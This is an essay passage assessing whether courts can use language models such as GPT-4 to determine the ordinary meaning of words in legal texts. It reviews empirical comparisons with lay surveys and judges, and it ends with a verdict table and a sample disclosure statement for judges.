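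The mistakes could be large. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bath with paint, the bath cracks and the paint ruins her walls. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her, but only 17 per cent of people did, presumably because paint isn't water. The prompt had told GPT-4 to consider how people understand "internal source", so it may have answered a narrower question than people did. A judge could cause the same mistake by asking about the wrong word.

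Other comparisons are more favourable. *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Martínez, 2025) uses disputes that courts had already decided. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78 per cent of the items, and on 83 per cent of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. Martínez concludes that models can match that consensus at least as often as the courts do. *The Ordinary Meaning Bot* (Kruse, 2026) repeats a 2020 survey about the word "vehicle", with GPT-4o playing 2,835 people with realistic backgrounds. The simulated answers did not differ significantly from the real ones (p = 0.915). This is encouraging, but it does not show that there is no difference. GPT-4o's training data could also have included material about the original survey, so a new survey would be a better test.

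*Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) compared GPT-4 Turbo with judges instead of the public. Across eight cases from another federal appeals court, the model and the court disagreed half the time about whether a text was ambiguous. Eight cases is a very small sample, and judges have different thresholds for calling a text ambiguous, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model understands ordinary speakers.

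In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude that models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers". Newsom could reply that he wants to use models as one aid among several, and that nobody requires a dictionary to predict survey results before a judge may consult it. That is a fair reply to anyone who trusts dictionaries more without evidence. But a dictionary's entry doesn't change when a lawyer rewords the question, and an 83 per cent match with the majority offers little reassurance when courts mostly hear the disputes on which people differ.

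Much stronger models have replaced most of those in these studies. Petersen and others found that GPT-5, the newest model tested, still fell short of matching human judgements even when its answers were stable. A model can therefore be consistent but wrong about usage, so getting the same answer ten times doesn't confirm that it is right.

Newsom compares his 30 answers to a survey in which people phrase things differently but broadly agree. However, ten answers from one model show how much randomness its settings add, not how much speakers disagree. If 60 per cent of Americans would call Snell's job landscaping, a model could still answer yes ten times out of ten. Asking three models helps somewhat, but they were trained on much of the same text and may share its errors.

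### Whether sight, touch or fear matters

Newsom's photographs are the best evidence that perception might matter. They made him less inclined to call the job landscaping, while ChatGPT, which hadn't seen them, leaned toward calling it that. A person born blind can know what landscapers do, so sight isn't necessary for knowing the word. It may still matter for applying the word to a particular yard, if people judge partly by how the result looks. Because current models accept both text and images, researchers could test this by giving some people and some models a written description of the work, giving others the photographs, and comparing the answers.

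Understanding "physically restrained" may not require experience of touch, even though the models' examples are hands, straps and handcuffs. People who have never worn handcuffs use the phrase without difficulty, and a model can learn from text that it is used for handcuffs and not for persuasion.

Fear is closer to what the judges disagreed about. The trial court found that the gun had terrorised the cashier and kept him where he stood. Rosenbaum accepted that the cashier had good reason to stay but denied that this was *physical* restraint. The judges wanted to know whether speakers use "physically restrained" for a person who stays put out of fear, and a survey could answer that even if the clerk who counted the replies had never felt fear. The objection that only a being that can feel fear could judge the point would be reasonable if they had wanted to know what the robbery was like for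 the cashier.

### Which social account the legal test assumes

The ordinary-meaning test fits Kripke's account of meaning best, since the test is whether a use agrees with the community's. During argument in one Supreme Court case, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that polling 100 ordinary speakers would be the most useful way to settle such questions. Newsom's ideal is a survey of every living speaker of American English. Neither method requires the speakers to have talked to one another about trampolines, so Davidson's triangulation isn't involved.

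Under the rule that Newsom follows, the words of a legal text take their everyday meaning unless something clearly indicates a specialised one. The public therefore needn't defer to landscape architects about what "landscaping" means in the way that the man who thought he had arthritis in his thigh had to defer to his doctor. A model that had absorbed a great deal of professional writing could get this test wrong by giving a word its specialised meaning.

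A poll wouldn't settle everything, however. *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation* describes ordinary meaning as a legal concept, not a linguistic one, and notes that American courts have no shared account of it. Suppose 55 per cent of people would call Snell's job landscaping. One judge might go with the majority, while another might call the word ambiguous and read it in the customer's favour, as the Eleventh Circuit was willing to do for the sake of argument. The second judge is closer to Brandom, because she asks what the insurer committed itself to by using a loose word and who should bear the cost. No model can settle this dispute by studying usage, since the judges already agree on how people use the word.

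### A member of the community or a record of it

If a model counted as an English speaker, its opinion about trampolines would carry as much weight as any other speaker's. A court that wouldn't decide a case by asking one passer-by therefore gains nothing by treating the model as a speaker. The model is useful to a court only as a record of what many other people have written, and the court can use that record without deciding whether the model's words refer to anything or whether the model means anything by them.

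A record raises different questions, such as whose usage it contains. Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", and it described only the sled. In the American South, where his court sits, the word can also mean a knitted cap. He takes this as a reminder to give models context. But a judge who didn't already know about the cap wouldn't have known what context to give, and she couldn't have told from the answer that a regional use was missing.

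Dates also matter, because Snell's policy is from 2017 and models learn from text of many periods, including text written since. That now includes Newsom's opinion and the many articles about it, so a current model asked whether an in-ground trampoline is landscaping may just repeat ChatGPT's answer from 2024.

Finally, lawyers can challenge a record only if they know the judge has used it. Scher argues that consulting a model may amount to an improper *ex parte* communication, meaning contact about a case without the parties present. Whether or not judicial ethics rules treat software that way, the judge can easily send both sides the questions and answers before ruling and let them try other wordings. Newsom disclosed everything he asked, which is a good start, but the parties saw it only after the case was over.

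| Question | Verdict | Confidence | What could change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is the claim? | A model can predict how ordinary speakers would apply a word; being able to define the word is not enough | High | A court that wanted only a definition |
| Does the model represent what it needs to? | It has the word's associations; nobody has shown that it represents the word's boundary | Moderate | An intervention that changes the verdict in every wording |
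| Does it track actual usage? | It often matches the majority, but not reliably enough to settle a close case | Moderate for GPT-4; low for current models | New surveys on disputed words, compared with current models |
| Does agreement between models add much? | Less than agreement between the same number of people | High | Models trained on separate bodies of text |
| Is perception needed? | Not to report usage; photographs may matter when applying "landscaping" | Moderate | A comparison of answers with and without photographs |
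| Is experience needed? | No, because the court is asking how people use the words | High | A legal test that asked what an event felt like |
| Which social account applies? | Agreement with a community of ordinary speakers, plus legal rules for unclear words | Moderate | A ruling that defined ordinary meaning differently |
| Is the model a member or a record? | A record, with gaps in region and date | High | A legal rule that gave models standing as speakers |

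A judge who wanted to use a model in a case like Snell's could defend this statement: "I asked the model named in the appendix the questions listed there, and gave both parties its answers and a chance to respond. I treat the answers as an imperfect summary of how people have written about landscaping. They can suggest readings for me to check, but they cannot settle whether this policy covers a trampoline."
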